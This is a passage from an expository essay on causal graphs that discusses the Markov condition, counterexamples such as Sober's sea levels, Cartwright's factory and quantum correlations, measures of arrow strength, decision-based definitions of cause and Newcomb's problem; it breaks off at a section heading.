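P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) = P(fᵢ(paᵢ, Uᵢ) = xᵢ) = P(xᵢ | paᵢ)

For any variable, we can number the variables so that everything it does not affect comes before it. The result therefore covers all the independences in the Markov condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Markov Condition* uses the same kind of numbering to turn the chain rule into the shorter product we used for the pavement.

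Step 2 also implies that two variables can be correlated only if both depend on a common error term.

The error terms must be jointly independent, not just pairwise independent. With the bell that rings when two coins match, any two of the three variables are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. If these three variables were the error terms of three other variables with no arrows between them, the Markov condition would fail even though no two of those other variables were correlated.

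### Three repairs

Yudkowsky's *Stuff That Makes Stuff Happen* (2012) presents a causal graph as a way of dividing an analyst's uncertainty into independent error terms. Suppose the analyst then discovers that two error terms, U_a and U_b, are correlated. Yudkowsky lists three direct repairs:

- draw an arrow from X_a to X_b;
- draw an arrow from X_b to X_a;
- add a variable X_c for whatever the two error terms have in common, and draw arrows from it to X_a and X_b.

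Yudkowsky applies Reichenbach's principle to the claim that a psychic cousin can name a card before looking at it, with no mechanism involved. If the cousin's guesses really do match the cards, then by the principle either the card affects the guess, the guess affects the card, or something else affects both. The analyst can draw a node for this common cause without knowing what it is.

We can always match the probabilities by adding a common cause X_c, since we can make X_c an exact copy of X_a. Once we know X_c, X_a can no longer vary, so it cannot be correlated with X_b. But adding X_c is only informative if it represents something in the world that affects both X_a and X_b. When philosophers argue about whether every correlation has a common cause, they are asking whether such a thing always exists.

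### Why expect the error terms to be independent?

Pearl and Verma's proof takes the independence of the error terms for granted. Papineau proposes that this independence is what makes one ordering of the variables the causal one. In his example, weight (W) and anxiety (A) both affect hypertension (H). With the coefficients set to 1 for simplicity, the equations are:

- W = e_W
- A = e_A
- H = W + A + e_H

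Suppose the three error terms are independent. We can rearrange the equations so that hypertension comes first:

- H = e*_H, where e*_H = e_W + e_A + e_H
- W = H + e*_W, where e*_W = −e_A − e_H
- A = H + e*_A, where e*_A = −e_W − e_H

Both sets of equations allow the same combinations of weight, anxiety and hypertension. But e*_H and e*_W both contain e_A and e_H, with opposite signs, so the new error terms are correlated. Only the original ordering has independent error terms, and in that ordering weight and anxiety are the causes.

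Papineau holds that X causes Y if and only if X is an ancestor of Y in a system of deterministic laws that has no cycles and has independent error terms. He once defended a theory closer to Spohn's, which built causation out of correlations, but now rejects it, partly because X can cause Y by two routes that cancel, leaving X and Y uncorrelated.

On the new theory, Reichenbach's principle holds for any correlation that such a system of laws produces. Papineau can therefore accept that some real correlations have no causal explanation, as long as something other than such a system produced them. The drawback is that an analyst can no longer infer a causal link from a correlation alone, but also needs some reason to believe that such a system produced it.

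### Sea levels and bread prices

The best-known counterexample to Reichenbach's principle comes from Elliott Sober's *Venetian sea levels, British bread prices* (2001). The sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both risen steadily, so years with unusually high water also tend to have unusually expensive bread. Suppose both are below their ten-year averages for the first five years and above them for the last five. If we pick one of the ten years at random, high water and expensive bread each have a probability of 1/2. The probability of both is also 1/2, but it would be 1/4 if they were independent.

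Nobody thinks that the sea affects the price of bread or that one cause drives both. San Pedro's *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* quotes a passage in which Sober attributes each rise to "endogenous" causes, meaning those internal to each process.

One reply is to look at yearly changes instead of levels. If a large rise in the sea level doesn't help predict whether the bread price rises by a lot in the same year, the changes are independent, and the levels are correlated only because both sets of changes add up over time. Papineau makes a related point. His way of explaining a correlation across years requires laws connecting one feature of a year with another feature of the same year. But we have one equation relating each year's bread price to the previous year's, and a separate equation doing the same for the sea level.

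Treating the calendar year as the common cause has the same defect as adding a copy of X_a. The year screens off the two quantities from each other, because neither varies once the year is fixed, but the year does not make bread expensive.

Sober thinks the attempts to rescue the principle fail. He also rejects a weaker principle that avoids the bread example. His argument uses cases from evolutionary biology, where two species can resemble each other because they inherited a trait from a common ancestor or because each evolved it separately.

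The example refutes Reichenbach's principle as a claim about all correlations. It is less of a problem for someone drawing a causal graph, who can usually check whether two quantities are both following a trend. They still need to decide whether their probabilities describe levels or yearly changes, because the two can call for different graphs.

### Patients selected by a common effect

Correlations can also come from how someone chose the sample. Suppose half of a population is anxious, half is overweight, and the two traits are independent. Suppose also that people have hypertension exactly when they are anxious, overweight or both. Three quarters of the population then have hypertension.

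A clinic that treats only hypertension will find that two thirds of its patients are anxious and two thirds are overweight. If these traits were independent among the patients, 4/9 would be both anxious and overweight, but only 1/3 are. So anxiety and weight are negatively correlated in the clinic's records, even though neither affects the other and they have no common cause.

All three of Yudkowsky's repairs would give the wrong graph here. The correct graph has arrows from anxiety and weight into hypertension, which makes hypertension a collider, and everyone in the clinic's records has the same value of it. We should therefore expect anxiety and weight to be correlated in the records, by the rules of d-separation. The Markov condition holds in the population as a whole, and an analyst will think it has failed only if they forget how the patients came to be in the records.

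Papineau explains the case by pointing out that the error terms for anxiety and weight are independent in the population but not among people with hypertension. The mechanisms are the same inside the clinic and outside it, so we cannot always tell from the mechanisms whether error terms are independent.

### The factory

In the 1990s the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright described a factory where a process produces a chemical with probability 0.8. Whenever it produces the chemical, it also produces a pollutant as a by-product, and otherwise it produces neither. The process is their only common cause, and neither substance causes the other. Given that the process is running, the probabilities are:

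- P(chemical) = 0.8
- P(pollutant) = 0.8
- P(chemical and pollutant) = 0.8

If the process screened off the two substances from each other, the last figure would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

The natural reply is that the description is incomplete. Perhaps 80% of batches get hot enough for a reaction to start, and the reaction always produces both substances. Once we know whether it started, each substance has a probability of either 0 or 1, so the two are independent. The same reply works whenever a full description of the causes would determine the outcome, because variables with fixed values cannot be correlated.

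Cartwright's example therefore requires real chance, which no further fact about the batch would remove. She can stipulate this, and the story still makes sense. That is a good reason to think that the Markov condition is not part of what we mean by a common cause. But it gives us no reason to think that the condition fails in actual factories, where we expect to find a further fact, such as the temperature, that explains the correlation.

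Some philosophers respond by joining the chemical and the pollutant with an undirected line, which represents a non-causal dependence. They still think the graph should show every correlation, but they no longer think arrows can always do so.

### Quantum correlations

Physics may provide the real chance that the factory needs. Suppose a source emits pairs of entangled photons, and the photons in each pair travel to different detectors. An experimenter can set each detector to one of three angles, 60 degrees apart, and each photon either passes or does not. For a suitable entangled state, quantum theory predicts that the two results always agree when the angles are the same and agree a quarter of the time when they are different.

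We can show that no common cause at the source screens off these results:

1. Suppose that there is such a common cause. Given its state, the two results are independent.
2. When the angles are the same, the results always agree. Two independent results can only be certain to agree if neither is left to chance, so the common cause must determine whether the photons will pass at each angle.
3. There are three angles but only two possible results, so at least two of the angles must have the same result.
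4. There are three ways to choose two different angles, and at least one of them gives agreement. If the experimenter chooses angles at random, independently of the source, the results at different angles must agree at least a third of the time.

This contradicts the prediction of a quarter. The argument is a version of a theorem that John Bell proved in 1964, and Papineau reports that experiments by Alain Aspect in the early 1980s supported quantum theory. An arrow from one detector to the other would avoid the problem, but the measurements can be so far apart that the influence would have to travel faster than light, which some interpretations of quantum mechanics accept.

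On interpretations where measurement results are random, the entangled state looks like a common cause that does not screen off its effects from each other. Schurz's *Interactive Causes* (2017) calls such causes interactive, with random decay as the main example, and revises the theory of causal graphs to accommodate them. It also shows that for some interactive models, any graph that reproduces the probabilities using only ordinary causes must violate faithfulness.

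Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, suggest that the two results may be parts of a single event, so that there are no separate variables to be correlated. This is hard to believe about the detectors' displays, since anyone can tamper with one and leave the other alone. It is more plausible for the states of the particles at the moment of measurement, because nobody can interrupt what happens to one without interrupting what happens to the other. They also consider the view that the results are separate events joined by a non-causal relation.

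Papineau accepts the exception but thinks it makes little difference in practice. Entangled particles usually interact with their surroundings before anyone could measure them together, and after that their measurement results are generally independent. The quantum case is probably the best evidence that the Markov condition is not a universal law, but it gives little reason to doubt the condition in cases involving pavements or patients.

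### Does manipulating things require the Markov condition?

Hausman and Woodward also defend the Markov condition in general, arguing that anyone who thinks we can use causes to manipulate their effects is already committed to it. Their argument relies on modularity, the assumption that each variable has a separate mechanism that someone could change without changing the others. We assumed this when we said that pouring a bucket of water on the pavement does not change how the season affects the rain.

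The core of the argument is roughly this. Suppose we know that it is summer. The sprinkler is still sometimes on and sometimes off, because of influences outside the graph such as the gardener's mood. If these influences act only on the sprinkler, they work like interventions on it. The sprinkler does not affect the rain, so intervening on the sprinkler leaves the chance of rain unchanged. Therefore, once we know the season, the sprinkler's state gives us no information about the rain. We can repeat this for other variables to get the rest of the Markov condition.

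The most doubtful step is assuming that each remaining influence acts on only one variable. This is false in Cartwright's factory, where whatever makes the chemical appear also makes the pollutant appear. Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, reply that a violation of the condition would involve spontaneous correlations, which people who think of causes as ways of manipulating things do not expect. That seems true of most people, but the factory is meant to be a case where their expectation is wrong.

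Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, argues that many ordinary machines are not modular. When the toast is done, a toaster's lever moves forward, which pushes the rack open and breaks the circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so nothing inside a working toaster moves the rack without the lever. By the same reasoning, if causes always had to be modular, nobody could build a bomb that can't be defused.

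Hausman answers that two effects of the same cause will still differ in some of their other causes, including the conditions that help produce each one. The bolts, for example, affect the rack but not the circuit. Cartwright thinks the bolts are part of what makes the machine this kind of toaster, rather than one of the causes operating within it. She also doubts that such factors would vary independently of one another, as his argument requires.

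Cartwright also argues that we don't need modularity to use or test a cause. Giving patients a medicine may help them partly because they feel cared for. Researchers usually deal with this by giving another group a dummy treatment and comparing the two, rather than by looking for a way to get the medicine into the body without this side effect. If the medicine raises the recovery rate by 30 percentage points, the dummy raises it by 10, and the effects add, then the medicine itself is responsible for 20. Even a researcher with an intervention that affected only the medicine would need to know that its effect through other routes was zero.

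But the toaster does satisfy the Markov condition. Once we know the position of the lever, we know the position of the rack and the state of the circuit, so neither gives further information about the other. The toaster is a problem for Hausman and Woodward's argument because it shows that the condition can hold for a reason unrelated to modularity.

Cartwright (2009), in *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two*, a reply first published in 2002, disputes both ideas and the connection between them. Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, acknowledge that Cartwright found gaps in their argument and reconstruct it. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, objects that the proof is still invalid. She adds that its premise is about whether a relation that passes a certain test must be causal, not whether causes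 can be used to manipulate their effects. Steel (2006), in *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition*, agrees that the argument is invalid and suggests a version that is valid but may not add much to the case for the condition.

Hausman and Woodward explain well why the condition holds when the influences outside the graph act on one variable at a time. Cartwright seems right that we can manipulate things even when this isn't true. An analyst who wants to rely on the condition therefore needs evidence about the particular system, which the idea of causation alone cannot provide.

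### Variables connected by definition

The examples so far mostly involve variables that describe different things. Two variables can also be correlated because of what they mean. Ignoring some smaller components, a person's total cholesterol is the sum of their low-density cholesterol (LDL) and their high-density cholesterol (HDL). Suppose that the following four combinations are equally common, with the risk of heart disease shown for each:

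| LDL | HDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 140 | 10% |
| 100 | 60 | 160 | 5% |
| 120 | 40 | 160 | 15% |
| 120 | 60 | 180 | 10% |

LDL and the total are correlated. Half of the people with an LDL of 120 have a total of 180, but nobody with an LDL of 100 does. We can try each of the three repairs.

The most natural option is to draw arrows from LDL and HDL to the total. The resulting graph satisfies the Markov condition, and the total does not need an error term. But the graph also permits impossible interventions. Setting the total deletes the arrows into it and leaves LDL and HDL as they were, so the graph allows someone to set the total to 180 while LDL stays at 100 and HDL at 40. No treatment could do this, because 100 and 40 do not add up to 180.

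We could put the total first, with arrows to both components and another arrow from HDL to LDL. This graph also fits the probabilities, but it implies that a drug that raises HDL by 20 must lower LDL by 20, because HDL has no effect on the total in this graph. In reality, the drug could leave LDL unchanged and raise the total.

Finally, we could add the complete state of the blood as a common cause of LDL, HDL and the total. It determines all three, so it screens them off from one another. But without arrows between them, the graph implies that lowering LDL while holding HDL fixed would leave the total unchanged, when in fact the total would fall.

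All three graphs match the probabilities but wrongly predict the effects of interventions. The correlation follows from arithmetic, so it needs no causal explanation.

James Woodward deals with such cases by restricting which variables can appear together in a causal graph. An intervention must be able to set each variable to any of its values, whatever values the others have. Philosophers call this requirement independent fixability. LDL and HDL satisfy it, but adding the total violates it, since any two of the three determine the third. LDL and the total violate it even without HDL in the graph, because nobody can have a total lower than their LDL.

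The analyst then has to choose between the components and the total. In the table, people with a total of 140, 160 or 180 all have an average risk of 10%, so a graph containing only the total would make cholesterol look irrelevant to heart disease. Yet reducing LDL from 120 to 100 lowers the risk by 5 percentage points at either level of HDL. An instruction to lower the total from 180 to 160 is also ambiguous, because a patient who follows it by lowering LDL ends up with a risk of 5%, while one who lowers HDL ends up with 15%.

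An analyst who needs all three variables can put them in one diagram, but should connect the total to its components with a link that isn't causal. The analyst must also treat any change in the total as a change in at least one component.

Logically related variables need the same treatment. Suppose someone draws a ticket from a set numbered 1 to 60, and we record whether the number is even and whether it is divisible by six. The two are correlated, but nobody could make the number divisible by six and leave it odd. We should instead use one variable for the number on the ticket. Hausman and Woodward treat the decay of a radium atom similarly. The atom emits a particle made of two protons and two neutrons, and they think a graph should have one variable for the particle instead of separate variables for the protons and the neutrons.

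Woodward's requirement depends on what we count as possible. Nobody can move the rack of an intact toaster separately from the lever, but someone with a spanner can undo the bolts that join them. If "possible" meant possible without altering the machine, the lever and the rack could not both appear in a causal graph, even though the lever moves the rack. The requirement should exclude only cases like total cholesterol, which no tool can separate from the sum of its parts.

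Some correlations that depend on logic pass the test. If two calculators work out the same product, their displays match, but someone could tamper with one display without changing the other. We therefore cannot explain this correlation by saying that the displays are one variable.

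## Should the purpose of the graph decide which arrows are left out?

An analyst who leaves out an arrow assumes an effect of exactly zero, which few real pairs of variables have. Regular watering encourages algae, for example, so a pavement may be very slightly more slippery when a sprinkler wets it than when rain does. Strictly, the pavement graph should then have an arrow from sprinkler to slippery. But if we drew every arrow we had some reason to suspect, we would soon have a fully connected graph, which encodes no independence assumptions. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, point out that anyone who describes nature with a causal graph first has to decide how detailed the description should be.

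Suppose a wet pavement is slippery with probability 0.81 if the sprinkler is on and 0.80 if it is off. The gardener assigns a utility of 5 to running the sprinkler and −10 to a slippery pavement. Adding an arrow from the sprinkler to slipperiness lowers the expected utility of running the sprinkler from −2.2 to −2.29. Leaving the sprinkler off has an expected utility of −1.44 either way, so the gardener makes the same choice with or without the arrow.

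Now suppose that running the sprinkler is worth 5.8 instead of 5. Without the arrow, the expected utility of running it is −1.4, so the gardener turns it on. With the arrow, it is −1.49, so the gardener leaves it off. Only the gardener's preferences have changed, and the pavement is the same as before. However, the two acts are so close in expected utility that choosing the wrong one lowers it by only 0.05.

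### The statistical cost of leaving out an arrow

Another way to judge an omission is to ask how much worse the graph fits the data. Suppose a distribution P fits a graph with an arrow from X to Y, and let Z stand for Y's other parents. We remove the arrow and look for the distribution Q that fits the smaller graph and is as close to P as possible. The usual measure of closeness is relative entropy:

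D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log₂ [P(v) / Q(v)]

The sum runs over every combination v of values of the variables. If P is true, D(P‖Q) is the average evidence against Q in each observation, in bits. One bit of evidence favours P over Q by a factor of two.

We can find the smallest possible loss in four steps:

1. P and Q both factorise into one term per variable, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one part per variable.
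2. Every variable except Y has the same parents in both graphs. Q can therefore copy P's terms for these variables, and their parts of the sum are zero.
3. Y's term in Q cannot depend on x, so the remaining loss is Σ P(x, y, z) log₂ [P(y|x, z) / Q(y|z)].
4. This equals Σ P(x, y, z) log₂ [P(y|x, z) / P(y|z)] plus Σ P(y, z) log₂ [P(y|z) / Q(y|z)]. The first sum does not contain Q. The second is never negative, and it is zero if Q(y|z) = P(y|z).

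The best fit without the arrow therefore loses exactly

I(X; Y|Z) = Σ P(x, y, z) log₂ [P(y|x, z) / P(y|z)]

This is the conditional mutual information between X and Y given Z. It measures how much X reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows Z, and it is zero only if X and Y are independent given Z.

With the summer figures, leaving out the arrow from sprinkler to slippery loses about 0.0001 bits per wet day. It would take about 10,000 wet days for the records to become twice as probable under the larger graph as under the smaller one.

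### Ignoring an arrow and cutting it

Janzing and colleagues derive the same quantity as the loss from ignoring an arrow, but they argue that it can greatly understate the arrow's strength. One of their examples is a vaccine that older people request more often. For a simplified version, suppose half the population is elderly and the vaccine lowers the risk of infection from 40% to 10% at every age. Suppose also that 98% of the elderly and 2% of the young take it.

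An analyst leaves out the arrow from vaccination to infection and draws one from age to infection instead. In the data, 10.6% of the elderly and 39.4% of the young become infected, and the analyst attributes this difference to age. Leaving out the vaccination arrow loses only 0.008 bits per person, because anyone who knows a person's age can guess whether they took the vaccine. But the analyst will conclude that vaccinating the young is pointless, when it would reduce their infection rate from 39.4% to 10%.

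To measure the arrow's strength, Janzing and colleagues treat it as a wire. They cut the wire and feed the loose end with random values of X, drawn from X's overall distribution. In the example, this amounts to handing out the same number of vaccinations at random. The infection rate would then be 25% in both age groups. The strength of the arrow is the relative entropy between the original distribution and this new one, which is 0.09 bits, about twelve times the cost of ignoring the arrow. In general:

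strength of X → Y = I(X; Y|Z) + D[P(Y|Z) ‖ P_cut(Y|Z)]

The second term is zero when X and Z are independent. In the most extreme cases, it is the only nonzero term. Suppose Z is a fair coin, X is an exact copy of it, and Y is 1 only when X and Z differ. Y is then always 0, so we can ignore the arrow from X to Y and still predict Y perfectly. But if we cut the arrow, Y would be 1 half the time, so the arrow's strength is one bit.

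Ordinary mutual information, which doesn't condition on anything, can err in the other direction. The reports of our two witnesses to a coin toss share about 0.32 bits of information, even though neither report affects the other.

Measuring the strength of each arrow separately can mislead an analyst who removes several. Suppose a sender transmits three copies of one bit, and a receiver accepts whichever value appears at least twice. Removing any one of the three arrows to the receiver doesn't change the value it accepts, so each arrow has a strength of zero, and an analyst who judged them one at a time could delete all three. But together they have a strength of one bit, because removing all three leaves the receiver with no information about what was sent.

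Janzing and colleagues say that the right measure may depend heavily on its purpose, and they do not insist on their own. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) recommends pairing each measure with a causal question it answers. For example, the strength of an arrow from X does not distinguish information that originates at X from information that X inherits from its parents. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) proposes a different measure that makes this distinction.

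### How a fraction of a bit can change a decision

None of these measures accounts for what the decision maker stands to gain or lose. Newcomb's problem shows how much this can matter. EDT counts the correlation between choice and prediction (rightly or wrongly), and we saw earlier that it takes one box once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. If the accuracy is a and both predictions are equally likely, the mutual information between choice and prediction is 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a). A graph with neither an arrow nor a common cause between the two loses this much information.

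| Accuracy | Cost of leaving them unconnected | EDT's expected payoff for one box | EDT's expected payoff for both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | 0.0000007 bits | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 51% | 0.0003 bits | $510,000 | $491,000 |
| 99% | 0.92 bits | $990,000 | $11,000 |

When the correlation is at the threshold, someone would need to watch about 1.4 million games before the records favoured a connected graph by a factor of two. Most statisticians would drop such a weak link, but any stronger correlation reverses the choice for an agent who uses EDT.

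An EDT agent who mistakenly treats the choice and the prediction as independent loses nothing exactly at the threshold, where the two acts have equal expected value. But at an accuracy of 51%, the mistake costs the agent $19,000 in expectation, even though the link carries only 0.0003 bits of information.

For small changes in probability, the statistical loss grows with the square of the change, while expected utility grows in proportion to it. Halving a weak correlation therefore cuts its information to a quarter but only halves its effect on expected utility. The threshold also depends on the stakes. If the opaque box might hold $10 million instead of $1 million, the threshold falls to 50.005%, and the information at the threshold is a hundred times smaller.

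So no fixed number of bits makes an arrow safe to ignore. Someone using a graph to make a decision should ask how much expected utility they could lose by leaving the arrow out. In the vaccine example, the fit to the data doesn't measure this loss in utility, because few young people take the vaccine and the statistical loss gives little weight to rare combinations. But those combinations are the ones that matter to a health service deciding whether to vaccinate the young.

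### Which mistake is worse?

Drawing an unnecessary arrow usually does less harm than leaving out a real one. Suppose the vaccine does nothing. This time 80% of the elderly and 20% of the young take it, and 40% of the elderly and 10% of the young become infected. An analyst who leaves out the arrow from age to infection will compare everyone who took the vaccine with everyone who didn't. The infection rates are 34% and 16%, so the vaccine appears to raise the risk by 18 percentage points. Collecting more data of the same kind will only make the analyst more confident in this estimate. The error also carries over to every later calculation that uses the estimate, such as how many infections a vaccination campaign would cause.

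An analyst who draws the arrow will compare people of the same age and correctly find no effect. If the arrow is a mistake and age has no effect on infection, this comparison still gives the right answer on average. But because few of the young took the vaccine and few of the elderly went without it, the analyst would need about 56% more people to get an estimate as precise as one that ignores age.

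Many extra arrows make the probabilities hard to estimate. Each additional true-or-false parent doubles the number of probabilities we need for a true-or-false variable, so we soon have too little data on each combination of the parents' values. Extra arcs for unrecorded common causes can be a worse problem because, as Elwert's slogan about exclusions implies, an analyst who rules out nothing may be unable to work out the effect at all.

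The asymmetry also assumes that the analyst knows which way the extra arrow should point. Suppose vaccination and infection both lead people to visit a doctor. An analyst who reverses these arrows will compare people with the same number of visits. Because doctor's visits are a collider, this comparison creates a correlation between them instead of removing one. When in doubt, it is better to include an arrow, but only if its direction is clear and there are enough data to estimate it.

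### Listing the graphs an analyst must rule out

A missing arrow is easy to overlook because there is nothing on the page to question. Haber, Wood and colleagues (2020), in *DAG With Omitted Objects Displayed (DAGWOOD)*, propose a procedure for finding the omissions that matter. It starts from a root graph, which represents the assumptions behind the analysis that researchers carried out and may differ from the graph they published. It then generates branch graphs, each an alternative that the researchers must rule out.

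A branch graph must change the root graph without creating a cycle. The change must also alter either the set of variables the researchers need to adjust for or the number of causal paths from the treatment to the outcome. Some branches add an arrow or a common cause, and others reverse existing arrows.

Suppose researchers estimate a vaccine's effect on infection by comparing people who visit a doctor equally often. Their root graph has arrows from doctor's visits to vaccination and infection, and from vaccination to infection. They also know that occupation might affect both vaccination and infection, but they have not adjusted for it. They would have to rule out five branches:

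- Occupation is a common cause of vaccination and infection.
- Vaccination and infection have some other common cause that nobody has thought of.
- Infection affects vaccination, perhaps because people seek the vaccine after an illness.
- Vaccination affects doctor's visits, which in turn affect infection.
- Vaccination and infection both affect doctor's visits.

The list depends on the effect the researchers want to estimate. In the case of the clinic that reminded a random half of its patients to take a drug, researchers might use the reminders to estimate the drug's effect on health. They would need to rule out any common cause of the reminder and health, which the random selection does, and any effect of the reminder on health that bypasses the drug. The list does not include a common cause of taking the drug and being healthy, because this method is designed to cope with one.

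Haber and colleagues treat a graph as invalid until its users have justified each assumption with theory, the study design or data. In most published work, the burden of proof is on critics, who have to find a flaw in the graph. Haber and colleagues describe causal models as "incredibly fragile" because one substantial violation is enough to make them fail.

The lists can become very long, but Haber and colleagues reply that the procedure only displays assumptions researchers had already made. They acknowledge that it cannot find the correct graph, and that justifying every item on the list doesn't guarantee a valid conclusion. The list also doesn't show how large each violation would have to be to change a decision. To judge that, researchers need a separate estimate of the missing effect's size.

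Researchers often state their assumptions without drawing a graph. A common one is conditional ignorability. In the vaccine example, this means that among people who match on certain background variables, those who take the vaccine do not differ systematically from those who don't in how they would fare with or without it. *On the Structural Basis of Conditional Ignorability* (Bareinboim and Plečko, 2025) argues that this assumption conceals a huge number of judgements about how the background variables relate to one another. With n such variables, the number of structures to consider can grow as fast as 4 to the power n², which has 61 digits when n is ten.

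One proposal is to group the background variables into one block and draw a graph with three nodes: the treatment, the outcome and the block. At most three arrows and three arcs can connect these nodes, and removing any of them is an explicit assumption. Conditional ignorability follows if there is no arc between treatment and outcome, and the block has an arc to at most one of them. This simple graph sometimes fails to support conditional ignorability when a more detailed graph would.

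### Defining causes by what someone can decide

So far, we have used the graph's purpose to decide which arrows we can leave out, but have treated the existence of an effect as a matter of fact. Some researchers go further and define the arrows themselves in terms of decisions. Heckerman and Shachter do this in *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (2013, first published in 1994) because they think it is easier to say what we use causes for than what causation is.

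This definition of cause begins with the choices available to a decision maker. A variable is unresponsive to these choices if it would turn out the same whatever the decision maker chose. The causes of a responsive variable are a smallest set of other variables that would have to stay the same for that variable to stay the same.

For example, suppose a doctor is deciding whether to recommend a treatment. The recommendation can affect whether the patient recovers, but only by changing whether the patient takes the treatment. Taking the treatment is therefore a cause of recovery with respect to the doctor's decision.

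Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, a follow-up from 1995, turn this definition into a procedure for drawing a graph. Together with a test from the first paper, it works roughly as follows:

1. Define each variable so precisely that a clairvoyant could state its value.
2. Ask the decision maker which variables would turn out the same whatever they chose. Put these first, and draw no arrows into them from the decisions.
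3. For each remaining variable, ask which decisions and earlier variables would have to stay the same for it to stay the same. Draw an arrow from each of these.
4. Add a further parent that describes how the variable responds to its causes. For recovery, this parent records whether the patient would recover only with the treatment, only without it, in both cases or in neither.
5. Ask which of the unresponsive variables are independent of one another, including the ones added in step 4.

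The variables added in step 4 serve the same purpose as Pearl's error terms, except that they need not be independent. Heckerman and Shachter say that decision makers are comfortable answering such questions.

On this definition, arrows depend on the user's options. If someone can only decide whether to smoke, their genes are unresponsive to the decision and so cannot be a cause of lung cancer with respect to it. If gene therapy becomes available, their genes and their smoking can both be causes. The direction of an arrow can change too. Placing weights on the movable lid of a gas cylinder sets the pressure, which determines the volume, but if the lid is fixed in position, the volume determines the pressure. Nobody can do both at once, so the arrow's direction depends on which one the user can do.

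Heckerman and Shachter allow the decisions to be imaginary, as long as the analyst specifies them. This is their reply to the objection that causation becomes too dependent on circumstances, since genes presumably affected cancer before anyone thought of gene therapy. They think specifying the decisions makes causal claims clearer. For instance, someone might believe that sex is a cause of breast cancer with respect to changing an embryo's chromosomes at conception, but not with respect to an operation at birth.

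Their definition also separates causing something from changing its probability. Suppose someone bets on the toss of a fair coin. The bet is a cause of winning, because whichever way the coin lands, a different bet would have changed the result. Yet the chance of winning is one half for either bet, so a graph containing only the bet and the result can match the probabilities without an arrow between them. Heckerman and Shachter say that such a graph is adequate for making the decision. But it is inadequate for working out whether someone who bet on heads and lost would have won by betting on tails, because it gives a probability of one half when the win would have been certain.

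In the other direction, Heckerman and Shachter claim that any variable unresponsive to a decision must be independent of it. They assume in their proof that the choice provides no evidence about the state of the world, an assumption that is false in Newcomb's problem as Nozick describes it.

The statistician Philip Dawid also uses decisions to give causal graphs their meaning, but in a different way. Richardson and Robins (2023) explain in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality* that Dawid adds regime indicators to the graph. A regime indicator is a non-random variable that specifies whether we are observing another variable or setting it, and to what value. In the vaccine example, its three values could be "people choose for themselves", "everyone gets the vaccine" and "nobody does".

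The indicator has an arrow to vaccination. Leaving out an arrow from the indicator to infection means assuming that, among people of the same age and vaccination status, the risk of infection is the same whether they or an experimenter chose their vaccination status. We could test this by comparing a survey with an experiment. Dawid's more recent version also includes a variable for the treatment each person would have taken if left alone.

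Richardson and Robins reformulate this theory by splitting each variable that someone might set into two halves. One half represents the value the variable would have had naturally and keeps the incoming arrows. The other represents the value someone gives it and keeps the outgoing arrows. They also assume that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway does not change the probabilities.

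The analyst decides in advance which variables the user could set, and these may be only some of the variables in the graph. A missing arrow from one of these variables means that setting it has no direct effect on the variable the arrow would have pointed to, while a missing arrow from any other variable implies only a conditional independence. The user's options therefore determine how much a missing arrow implies, rather than whether the arrow should be there.

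Richardson and Robins also point out that a missing arrow can mean either that there is no direct effect on the probabilities in a population or that there is no direct effect on any individual. Leaving out the arrow from the bet to the result is correct on the first reading and wrong on the second. They make a related objection to Pearl's assumption of independent error terms, which is untestable and, in their view, much stronger than most purposes require.

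Schenone (2017), in *Causality*, derives the graph from a decision maker's preferences. The decision maker first chooses a policy that sets some variables, then chooses among bets on the others, which are left to nature. The bets they prefer reveal their beliefs under each policy. In Schenone's example, the variables are a person's ability, education and lifetime earnings. Education causes earnings if the decision maker's beliefs about earnings differ between two policies that set ability to the same level but education to different levels.

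Schenone then lists axioms that these preferences should satisfy. The first requires the variables to be logically independent, which excludes cases like total cholesterol and its components. Two more require, roughly, that a variable's causes be the most immediate sources of information about it. Schenone proves that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if a unique causal graph represents them. The graph has an arrow from one variable to another exactly when the first causes the second by the definition above. Schenone thus derives from the axioms Pearl's assumption that a graph can represent causation. A fourth axiom is necessary and sufficient for calculating the effects of policies from ordinary probabilities.

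Schenone's arrows depend on the decision maker's beliefs, but not on which options are actually available, because the policies include every way of setting every variable. They do not depend on the stakes either. If the decision maker thinks the sprinkler makes a wet pavement even slightly more slippery, the graph must have an arrow from sprinkler to slippery, whether or not this effect would ever change the gardener's choice.

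## In Newcomb's problem, may the choice and the prediction be left unlinked?

The simplest graph of Newcomb's problem has three variables and two arrows:

choice → money ← prediction

The prediction determines what the predictor puts in the opaque box, so the contents do not need a variable of their own. The graph has one arrow from the choice to the money and another from the prediction to the money. Nobody disputes these arrows, because the payout depends both on which boxes the agent takes and on what the predictor expected. The graph has no arrow between the choice and the prediction, and no common cause of them. The only path between them passes through the money, which is a collider, so d-separation implies that the choice and the prediction are marginally independent.

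Suppose that half of all players take one box, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time about each kind of player. In 1,000 games, we should expect:

| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes one box | 495 | 5 |
| Player takes both boxes | 5 | 495 |

A graph that leaves the choice and the prediction unlinked describes these games incorrectly. If the two were independent, each cell would contain 250 games. The predictor would correctly expect one box in 25% of games instead of 49.5%, and would be right only half the time overall.

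Selective record-keeping could produce a similar table even if the choice and the prediction were not linked. If someone kept only the games that paid exactly $1,000,000 or exactly $1,000, every prediction in the records would be correct, because a wrong prediction pays either nothing or $1,001,000. But in Newcomb's problem the predictor is right in games generally, so something other than selection must connect the choice and the prediction.

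### A common cause and a cut arrow

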